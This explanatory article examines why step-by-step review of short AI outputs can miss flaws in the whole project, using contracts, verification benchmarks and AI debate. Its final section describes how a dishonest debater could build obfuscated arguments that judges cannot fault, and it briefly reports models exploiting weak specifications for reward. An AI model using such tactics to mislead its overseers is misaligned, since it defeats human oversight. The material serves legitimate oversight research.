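# When each short AI output is acceptable but the whole project is flawed

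## Short AI tasks, step-by-step review and the claim at issue

People now build programs, research papers and safety assessments by sending an AI model many short requests and checking each answer before they use it. A developer asks for a function, reads it, runs it, keeps it and asks for the next one. A scientist may do the same with an analysis or a paragraph. The practice is based on the plausible idea that a person who has approved every piece of a project has in effect approved the whole project.

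### How the work is done

The best record of people giving AI short tasks and reviewing each step comes from software. AI coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands, can work through long tasks alone, but experienced developers often give them short ones. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. The 13 gave their agents a median of 1.8 instructions per prompt. Two had drawn up plans of 70 and 71 instructions with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Another wrote out three stages for a new feature and ended his prompt with "Please do just step 1 now." Nine of the 13, all doing familiar work, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three working outside their own field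 let the agent lead and mostly watched its decisions and the running program.

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) similarly recommends asking for one focused improvement, testing it, reverting it if it causes problems, and only then moving to the next.

In practice, many developers review less than the advice recommends. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share could well be lower.

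Advocates of short tasks think them safer than giving an AI system a long-term goal, for two reasons. The first is that a person can compare each short output with the request and stop or redirect the work before anything else depends on it. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues that autonomy removes the person who would check each step, and that unchecked errors compound over a long run. The second reason is that a system with a long-term goal might do harmful things to reach it. Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that many AI services, each confined to its own task, could together do whatever a single general agent could. According to a summary of his proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service working on a bounded task is safer because it runs no long-term planning process, and so has no general use for the intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, that would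 make a powerful planner dangerous. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists three risks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and gives the highest chance of catastrophe, 20–25%, to training that rewards AI systems for outcomes on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Some researchers would go further and have people supervise an AI system's process instead of its outcomes.

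There is little direct evidence for the proposal. The strongest example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which split a task into pieces so small that language models completed them all without a mistake. The method assumes that a task can be split into steps simple enough for a model to solve with reasonable probability, and the paper leaves open which kinds of task are hard to split this way. For longer and messier work, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, treats splitting long objectives into manageable sub-tasks as a plausible hypothesis. None of the studies it cites includes a benchmark that measures whether the approach preserves an objective over hours or days.

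### Steps, acceptance and correctness

A *step* is one short AI output produced for one request, such as a code change, a paragraph or an analysis. *Per-step review* means that a person or a program judges each step against its request before the work continues. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, uses a slightly wider definition, in which the developer evaluates the AI's work against "goals, requirements, or quality criteria" before accepting it or proceeding. These goals can apply to the whole project, whereas a request covers only one part of it.

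An *accepted step* is a step that passed review, whether or not it is correct. Reviewers sometimes accept incorrect steps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% said that their agents often produced output that was plausible and wrong. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say one reason is that nobody formed an intention before the code existed, so the reviewer has to reconstruct one and check the code against it. One of them expects review to become "performative" on teams with more changes than they can thoughtfully evaluate. Tests help, but *Ten Simple Rules* warns scientists that AI-written code can pass its tests and still solve the problem in a scientifically inappropriate way.

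A *project-level flaw* is a defect of the finished project that is not a defect of any one step judged against its own request. An O'Reilly article gives a good example, a composite based on a common pattern. An agent writes a clean 340-line change that adds a new way to save customer records. The tests pass, and a reviewer three months into the job approves it. Two weeks later someone notices that the records saved this way have no entries in the audit log. The change writes straight to the database, bypassing the internal service that creates those entries. The team had banned such direct writes two years earlier, but the agent never received the document recording that decision, and the reviewer had not read it. Judged only against the request for a way to save records, the change was fine.

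### The argument for trusting reviewed steps

Spelled out, the idea that review of the steps protects the project has three premises.

- (A) Reviewers judge each short output correctly.
- (B) The few wrong steps they accept do little damage.
- (C) If every step is correct, the project is correct.

Therefore a project is sound if reviewers have passed its every step.

Premise C covers the ideal case, in which no step has a flaw. Under premise A, a real project is close to that ideal, and under premise B, being close is good enough. If any of the three is removed, the conclusion no longer follows.

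Premise A rests on the steps being short. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of one very large software change, reports that when a change spans hundreds of interdependent files, no reviewer can hold all the dependencies in mind, and review stops being a realistic safeguard. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but they arrive faster than people can read them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. People who oversee AI systems also tend to trust them more than they should, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). So A is at best roughly true, which is why the argument needs B.

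People usually defend B by arguing that mistakes come to light later. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues accept this for most fields, where later research or the behaviour of the real system often exposes errors that nobody caught at the time. They worry about alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. B may therefore hold for a web page that the team can repair later, but not for an irreversible decision.

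Safety engineers gave up some time ago on the intuition that makes Premise C look the most plausible of the three, that something made entirely of correct parts must itself be correct. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can result when parts that have not failed interact in unsafe ways, and that an organisation whose employees all do their jobs reliably can still be unsafe if the jobs serve other goals. In a passage reproduced in *System safety* (2018), Leveson calls accidents caused by such interactions "component interaction accidents" and distinguishes them from the more familiar accidents in which a component breaks.

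A and C are also in tension. Cutting a project into finer steps makes each step easier to judge, but it does not remove the dependencies that made the large change unreviewable. Those dependencies now run between steps, where a reviewer who compares one step with one request has no reason to look.

### A billing program that charges nothing

Suppose a company charges $0.0049 for each use of its service and builds its billing program through separate requests to an AI model. Prices below one cent are ordinary. *Model usage-based pricing*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, gives the example of a storage business that charges 0.05 cents per megabyte, and commercetools' *High-precision pricing* mentions distributors of cabling, chemicals and fasteners who price in fractions of a cent.

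The developer first asks for code that rounds every line item to whole cents. The model writes it, and the developer tries a few values: $2.349 becomes $2.35, and $0.0049 becomes $0.00. Both are right, so the step passes. The next request is for code that sums the line items into an invoice total. The developer checks that on a short list, and it adds correctly. Then a customer uses the service 10,000 times in a month, and each use becomes a line item. The customer owes

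10,000 × $0.0049 = $49.00.

The program rounds each of the 10,000 items to $0.00, so the invoice total is $0.00. At a slightly higher price of $0.0051, each item would round up to a cent, and the invoice would charge the customer $100.00 for $51.00 of use.

Each change did what the developer had asked for. A careful reviewer could not have rejected the first one on general principles, because rounding each item before adding is a real commercial rule. Stripe rounds the tax on invoices this way. LogiSense, which makes billing software, does the reverse. According to an older version of its documentation, the system calculates invoice items to 11 digits of precision and adds them before rounding the total, to avoid losing revenue on each item. Which order suits a business depends on how small the items are and how many are on each invoice, and the developer mentioned neither in the two requests.

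A little arithmetic shows how much the two correct steps do guarantee. Rounding to the nearest cent moves an item by at most half a cent, and the summing code adds nothing to the error. For an invoice of *n* items, then,

|printed total − true total| ≤ *n* × $0.005,

which for 10,000 items allows an error of up to $50. The company needed a total that was right to the cent, and no combination of the two steps promises that.

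Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem too. If the 10,000 items had many different prices, some would round up and others down, and most of the error would cancel. If each rounding error is an independent random amount, evenly spread between minus half a cent and plus half a cent, its standard deviation is about 0.29 cents. The standard deviation of the total is 100 times as large (the square root of 10,000), or about 29 cents. A tester with a mixed basket of goods would see a small discrepancy, if any. With identical prices, all 10,000 errors are the same size and in the same direction, so they add up to $49.

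The developer did make a mistake by asking for the rounding too early, but that doesn't make premise C true. Per-step reviewers check only whether each output meets its request, not whether the requests were the right ones or in the right order. Running the finished program once on that customer's data for the month would have exposed the fault.

### Ways for a reviewed project to fail

The billing program's failure is about as simple as possible, involving two steps and one line of arithmetic. Larger projects can fail in more ways.

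Errors carried forward defeat premise B because a reviewer can accept a slightly wrong step that later steps build on. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how, when agents work on long tasks, a small early error can grow into a severe failure whose harm comes late and is hard to trace. Conflicting assumptions arise when, for example, one step stores prices in dollars and another reads them as cents, though either unit would have been fine if both steps had used it. Designs nobody chose build up over many requests. In Spatie's *Locally great, globally drifting*, a developer reviewing an AI-written product found that most files were good individually, but that the product had three different ways of showing an empty screen. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code growing more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Similarly, research can reach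 an invalid conclusion when every analysis is competent but the paper's main claim does not follow from them. Evidence is wrongly added up when the findings are sound but the overall judgement is not, for instance because someone counted five tests with the same blind spot as five independent reasons for confidence.

All of these flaws can be accidental, and the claim at issue does not cover flaws that an AI system plants deliberately. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even research agents with no intention of sabotage could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments.

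## When correct parts guarantee a correct whole

Premise C, that correct steps make a correct project, fails for the billing program but holds in some settings, and computer scientists have worked out in detail which ones. They call a property *compositional* if the whole must have it whenever every part meets its stated conditions. A reviewer can check such a property one piece at a time.

### Contracts and Hoare's rule

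The standard method goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described a piece of code by two conditions. In the notation most people now use, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before the code S runs, condition Q holds once it has finished. For example,

{x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}

is true, because adding one to a positive number gives a number above one. Hoare's rule of composition joins two such statements:

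from {P} S1 {Q} and {Q} S2 {R}, infer {P} S1; S2 {R},

where S1; S2 means running S1 and then S2. If the second line of the program is z := 2y, then {y > 1} z := 2y {z > 2} is also true, and the rule gives z > 2 at the end whenever x is positive at the start. One person can check the first line and another the second, and neither has to see both.

The rule works because the first piece of code guarantees Q, the condition the second relies on. Suppose the second line instead divides by y − 2. It then needs y to be anything except 2, and y > 1 doesn't ensure that. Each line does what its author intended, but the program crashes whenever x is 1.

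For a whole function, programmers call the pair of conditions a *contract*. It states what the function requires of its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Whoever calls the function must make sure the requirement holds and may then rely on the guarantee (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026, *FM-Agent*). Some programming languages, such as Dafny, have contracts built in. A Dafny programmer writes the two conditions after the words "requires" and "ensures", and a verifier tries to prove that the function meets its contract for every possible input, where a test would try only a few. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds the whole numbers up to *n*. It requires *n* ≥ 0 and ensures that the result is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Any other code can call it with 100 and rely on getting 5,050 without anyone rereading the loop inside.

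### The billing program with contracts

Each step of the billing program has a natural contract. Let *p*ᵢ be the exact charge on item *i* and *r*ᵢ the rounded charge. The rounding function ensures that each *r*ᵢ is a whole number of cents and that |*r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| ≤ $0.005. The summing function ensures that the total *T* equals *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ. Both functions satisfy their contracts, but together the contracts guarantee only that *T* is within *n* × $0.005 of the exact total, the bound given earlier.

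The promise that would have exposed the flaw concerns the invoice as a whole:

|*T* − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)| ≤ $0.005.

In words, the printed total must be within half a cent of the exact charges. If the developer had attached this requirement to the finished program, the verifier would have failed to prove it. The summing function receives only the rounded amounts, and adding 10,000 zeros correctly cannot recover $49. The developer would have seen the failure as soon as they combined the two steps, before any customer saw an invoice.

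Adding before rounding, the order LogiSense's documentation describes, fixes the error. If the program stores prices as exact decimals, the sum *t* equals *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ exactly. Rounding then ensures |*T* − *t*| ≤ $0.005. With "*t* equals the exact sum" in place of Q, Hoare's rule yields the promise, which guarantees a correct invoice. This proof requires someone to write down the promise first, and neither of the developer's requests contained it.

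### Invariants, types and parts that run together

When a program repeats a step thousands of times, stating a new condition after each repetition is tedious. An *invariant* is a single condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it still holds after ten thousand steps.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, show how easily a set of invariants can fall short. In their example a number *a* starts at 0, and a loop with a counter *j* runs from 1 to *m*, each time adding one to *a* or subtracting one. The goal is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. Two invariants are enough:

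- *a* lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1.
- *j* lies between 1 and *m* + 1.

The loop stops when *j* exceeds *m*. Since *j* ≤ *m* + 1 also holds, *j* must then be exactly *m* + 1, and the goal follows. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for invariants, it gave the bound on *a* and the lower bound on *j* but left out *j* ≤ *m* + 1. Each statement it gave was true and was preserved by every pass through the loop, so a reviewer checking them one by one would have approved them all. But the goal did not follow, because the statements allow the loop to end with *j* = *m* + 50 and *a* = *m* + 49.

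Projects built from many requests can have invariants too. In the example of the missing audit entries, the ban on direct database writes was one. If every change keeps all customer records going through the internal service, the log stays complete after any number of changes, so reviewers can judge them one at a time, but only if they know the invariant.

Most programmers already rely on type checkers, which are a simpler tool related to contracts. A type is a label on data, such as "whole number" or "text", and the checker confirms that every function receives data with the labels it expects. If all the calls match, no function will receive text where it needs a number. The guarantee covers only the labels. Both steps of the billing program handled "amounts", so a type checker could not catch the error. If the developer had defined separate types for exact and rounded amounts, and made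 the summing function accept only exact ones, the faulty program would not have compiled.

Hoare's rule as given above suits parts that run one after another. For parts that run side by side, engineers use *assume-guarantee* contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines one as a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what a part assumes about its inputs and *G* is what it guarantees about its outputs as long as *A* holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI refund agent. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and it guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit.

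There is an exact rule for combining such contracts. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) treats *A* and *G* as sets of possible behaviours, and counts a contract as kept whenever its assumption fails. For two parts, the combined contract is then

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂, and *A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (everything outside *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

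The whole guarantees everything its parts guarantee. It assumes everything they assume, except what their own guarantees cover. Suppose the policy service guarantees valid limits as long as the customer database is up to date. Together, the agent and the service need only an up-to-date database to guarantee refunds within valid limits. If the database is out of date, the agent can pay out far too much while still meeting its contract.

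Parts can also depend on each other in a circle. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) lets a part assume *A* at every moment and requires it to guarantee *G* at every moment. Circular guarantees of this kind can be sound. If each of two programs guarantees that it will never send a corrupt message unless it has already received one, neither can be the first to send one, so no corrupt message ever appears. Circular guarantees that something will eventually happen are riskier. If each program guarantees a reply once it has received a message from the other, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees.

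### Properties that do not carry over

Programs can get stuck in the same way without any promises. Programs that share data usually take a *lock* on it, which makes others wait until the first has finished. Suppose one program moves money from account X to account Y, locking X and then Y, while another moves money the other way and locks Y first. Each always finishes when run alone, but if they run together, each may take its first lock at the same moment and then wait forever for the other's. Programmers call this a deadlock, and testing often misses it because it happens only when the timing coincides. The usual fix is a project-wide rule that every program takes its locks in one fixed order, which makes a circle of waiting programs impossible. Reviewers can then check the rule one program at a time.

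Running time causes trouble for a simpler reason. Suppose one function looks up a customer in a fifth of a second, which is fast enough for a single lookup, and another correctly prints a report on all customers by calling the first function for each. With 5,000 customers, the report takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Running times add up predictably, so the second developer could have worked this out in advance if the contract had included the lookup time.

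A system has *non-interference* if what its ordinary users see does not depend on its secret inputs. Connecting two systems that have this property can produce one that lacks it. Suppose two programs send secret messages to each other, and the first also receives secret messages from outside. At some point both stop, and each publicly announces whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each program on its own sends a random number of messages, so nobody can infer anything from its announcement about what it received. Once they are connected, however, both programs count every message that passes between them. Their announcements therefore differ exactly when an odd number of messages has come from outside, so anyone who compares them learns whether that number is odd or even.

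McCullough (1988) took up this problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Two years later, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described a property called restrictiveness, which also limits what users can infer about secrets. Connecting any collection of restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) then proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback. In the example, the messages running both ways are the feedback. If the second program sent its messages somewhere else, its random count would hide the secret again.

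### When local checks are enough

Premise C is safe, then, under four conditions:

- The requirement for the whole project follows from the contracts of its parts.
- The contracts are complete, so that they cover everything the other parts and the users depend on.
- The check is exact, so that a part passes only if it really meets its contract.
- The requirement describes what people actually wanted.

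In the billing program, the requirement for the invoice did not follow from the contracts of the two functions. Incomplete contracts are harder to notice, because everything appears to pass. Breen and colleagues found this with AxDafny, a system in which a language model writes Dafny code and its proof, then repairs them using the verifier's error messages. It verified 75 of 100 easy problems from programming competitions. When the team translated those 75 programs into Python and ran the competitions' own tests, only 32 passed. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. On problems of medium difficulty, 52 programs verified and six passed the tests. The failures came partly from the slow translation from Dafny to Python and partly from the contracts, which specified the right answers but generally set no limits on time or memory.

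*When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) tested how well language models find gaps in contracts written for Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. Researchers deliberately weakened the contracts and had the models look for examples that exposed the missing obligations. The models did 22.2 percentage points better when they received no feedback from the compiler, the verifier or the tests. The feedback may have steered them towards code that behaved as intended, and away from the unusual code that would have revealed the gap. The result did not carry over to Dafny, where the strongest models were already near the maximum score.

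Ding and colleagues give up exactness to check much larger programs. Their tool, FM-Agent, writes contracts in plain English and has a language model judge whether each function meets them. In a preliminary test, the model predicted the output of small functions correctly in 438 of 444 cases. If its judgements about contracts were equally reliable, it would get about 14 wrong in a program of a thousand functions. The tool reports a bug only after producing a test that triggers it, which removes false alarms but cannot recover bugs the model missed, so a clean result does not prove that a program is correct. The tool still found 522 new bugs in programs of 11,000 to 143,000 lines. AI coding agents had written all of these programs, and the developers had already tested them and in some cases had several AI agents review the code.

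One bug that Ding and colleagues discuss also shows why the source of a contract matters. A C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code has a function that decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of 16 characters. The list leaves out "n", so the function rejects "nullptr", a keyword in newer versions of C. When a model wrote a contract by reading the function, it copied the mistake, and the function met the contract. The function failed when the model instead wrote the contract from the code that calls it, because that contract covered the keywords of every C standard up to the newest. A reviewer who infers the purpose of a change from the change itself can miss a mistake in the same way.

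### Proof assistants

Mathematicians and software engineers come closest to meeting all four conditions when they use a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Coq. The user states a theorem and writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every inference in it. If the kernel accepts them all, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, however long the proof is and even if no human has read it, so premise C is true for proofs of this kind.

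AI models have become very good at writing machine-checked proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, the lemmas (intermediate theorems) of Iris one at a time. Iris is a Coq framework for proving that programs which share memory behave correctly, and a single lemma can take an expert days. The researchers' system, Aria, sent each attempt to the Coq kernel, returned any errors to the model, and allowed up to thirty tries. It also blocked the commands that let an author declare a lemma true without proving it. The model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris, and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. Coq proofs of these lemmas were already public, so the model may have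 seen some in training. The model also proved 72 lemmas that Iris's developers had not yet carried over to Lean.

Aria's success also shows how much people had already done. Experts had spent more than a decade deciding which lemmas Iris needed and stating each one so that later lemmas could use it, so the model received a project already divided into parts that fit together.

A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem and its definitions mean what their author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. An accountant who defined profit as revenue minus cost in natural numbers could prove many theorems about it that Lean's kernel would accept, but in all of them a company that lost money would have a profit of 0.

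Writing a correct formal statement can be slow even for experts. Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), reports that a team of specialists formalising a result of the mathematician Peter Scholze needed a month to state a key intermediate theorem in Lean. Tan also trained language models by rewarding them whenever a verifier accepted their Dafny programs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the improvement came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the tasks prone to this and let the models make several attempts with feedback, the share of programs passing rose from 9.7% to only 31.1%.

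Researchers who write formal specifications make mistakes too. Breen and colleagues had a language model compare their 250 Dafny specifications with the original problem statements, and corrected 14 specifications as a result. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand every specification in *Vero*, a set of 43 software projects in Lean. They then allowed AI agents to submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, that several specifications contradicted one another, or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. The team acknowledges that the method is limited, because a specification can be possible to satisfy and still describe the wrong thing. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) consider judging the quality of specifications the main obstacle to proving that AI-written code does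 what its users intended.

### When the AI has to make the parts fit

Most people who build a project through short requests have no ready-made contracts, so the AI would have to write them too. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can do this. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contains 400 Dafny programs of two to five functions each. In 300 of them the functions form a chain, where each function's output is the next one's input, and in the other 100 the calls branch. The model receives each program without its contracts and must write new ones that let Dafny verify it. Within eight attempts, the best model succeeded on 2% of the chained programs, and most models on less than 1%. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had verified more than 58%.

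Xu and colleagues call one common failure *specification fragility*. In their example, one function correctly adds up the digits of a number, and the next requires a non-negative input. A sum of digits is never negative, but the model left this out of the first function's contract. Dafny can use only what the contract states, so it cannot confirm that the second function's requirement is met, and verification of the whole program fails. The omission looks harmless to anyone checking the first function alone.

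The 2% measures how often the models wrote contracts that made it possible to prove a DafnyCOMP program correct. The programs themselves were already correct. The comparison with 58% is not quite like for like, because DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, leaves the contracts in place and removes only the hints that help the verifier, such as loop invariants. The drop therefore reflects a different task as well as longer programs.

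Newer systems do better with both kinds of task. AxDafny, which can correct its work after each error message, verified 92.7% of DafnyBench, against 68.5% for the same model with a single attempt. Vero, published in August 2026, is a much harder test of composition. Its 43 projects contain 2,705 specifications, and in the main version of the test the agent must write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, using GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Ye and colleagues count only complete projects as successes, because the code may violate a specification that hasn't been proved.

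These results are far better than near zero, and they suggest why the remaining projects are difficult. The agents failed most often, 47.1% of the time, on specifications requiring that an output account for all the relevant inputs, which nobody can establish by examining a single call. Specifications that merely involved several modules were not much harder than others. In some projects, rewriting one part broke proofs elsewhere. Agents that completed a project nearly always built a library of shared lemmas, with at least one lemma serving two or more specifications in 80 of 82 completed runs. In the other projects, the unproved specifications typically came in clusters that depended on the same few missing invariants, so more attempts at each one separately would not have helped.

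## Long arguments in which no one can find the wrong step

Most projects have no verifier to prove their steps, so they depend on premise A, that reviewers judge each short output correctly. A long argument whose conclusion everyone knows to be false is a hard test of this premise. At least one step must be wrong, but sometimes neither the reviewers nor the author can say which. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge directly.

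### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system answers a question, another attacks the answer, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large code change. The attacker claims one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the defender traces the function through that input. The attacker disputes one line of the trace, a library call. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the production system runs a different version. The person now has to look up a version number but doesn't have to understand the whole change.

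In *recursive* debate, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims that together imply it. The other, Bob, picks the subclaim he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one. They repeat this until a subclaim is small enough for a person to judge. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false at every level, so Bob will win if he always picks a false one. With ten subclaims per split and six levels, the full argument has a million subclaims at the bottom level, but the person judges only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) similarly finds that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript.

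All this assumes Bob can tell which subclaim is false. The 2018 proof that debate can settle very hard questions relies on both debaters having unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### The factoring example

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument has a few wrong steps hidden among a great many correct ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

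Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with an example about prime numbers that goes back to Barnes:

1. The question is whether a very large number *x* is prime. In fact, *x* is the product of two randomly chosen primes.
2. Both debaters run the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. Both now know that *x* is not prime.
3. Alice claims that it is. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims of each interval that it contains no factor of *x*.
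4. Bob picks an interval. Alice divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
5. They continue until an interval is small enough for a person to check by division. Unless Bob has picked an interval containing a factor every time, Alice's last claim is true and she wins.

If *x* were 8,633, which is 89 × 97, Bob could find a factor with a pocket calculator. But when *x* has several hundred digits, picking the right interval every time amounts to factoring *x*, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

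A reviewer could judge any of the smallest intervals correctly, so premise A holds for them, but there are too many for anyone to review them all. The large intervals are few enough to review, but nobody can judge them. Changing the size of the intervals only replaces one problem with the other.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring argument would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be hard. They were more worried about ordinary arguments. In their experiments, people debated physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, in front of judges who had passed a reasoning test but had missed at least one easy physics question. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long, and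 two had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. According to a reply under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments. The arguer starts with a false conclusion F, chooses a statement S that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "S" and "if S, then F". If S is true, the second claim is false, and if S is false, the first one is. Exactly one claim is wrong, and nobody who is unsure about S can say which. A slightly more elaborate method, which splits true claims only into true ones, turns these two claims into four, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

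Alice does this on purpose, but people can get into the same position by accident. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and whoever wrote it probably can't either.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debates that an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in terms a person can judge. For a program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

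Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, keeps the recursion but changes the debaters' jobs. Alice, the prover, still answers the question and splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false subclaim and only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

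After each split, Alice's reward depends on the gap between Bob's earlier probability for the claim and the probability implied by his new estimates for its subclaims. She gains in proportion to the gap if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is in the other direction. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also receives a reward at the start that is larger, on average, the more probable Bob thinks her answer is. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late gains more than she lost earlier.

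Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor of *x*. Bob says that each claim of "no factor here" is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one of them is false, which fits his belief that *x* is not prime. Alice must now find an error in his numbers. Suppose she says that 90% is too low for some interval, and a person checks it at once. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

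0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate, and Bob doesn't have to locate it either.

The theorem bounds Alice's reward using *d*, the number of rounds, and *ρ*, a measure of how fragile the argument is. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is not too fragile, her expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. But for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. Because the guarantee is only about averages over many questions, a person watching one debate can't be certain who was right, and the debate may never expose the wrong step.

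Bob needs more computing than Alice, by a factor that does not depend on how hard her subclaims are but grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a split. Part of that factor is 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, or about a billion for ten, so the method suits only splits into a few subclaims.

### Why the argument must be stable

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and that two-thirds do. The conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. The chance of that is at most four times the average chance that a supporting study is wrong, so *ρ* is 4.

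If an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be correct, one wrong step in a random place gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but always overturns the conclusion, so *ρ* is 1,000. Mathematical proofs are like this, and so are arguments that a program has no bugs. An honest Alice who has only a fragile argument loses even when she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety. They argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

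Barnes objected in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her concern in 2020 had been how to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't solve that. She still hoped that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice, or that some protocol could recognise when debaters would know which branch held a flaw. Irving agreed. In another reply he said that the two debaters, Alice and Bob, must be similar systems, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob could not defend against.

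The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this. No published experiment seems to have trained AI systems with the protocol. Experiments with other forms of debate have found some signs that debate helps weaker AI judges, but Irving considers most of these experiments too small to detect obfuscated arguments.

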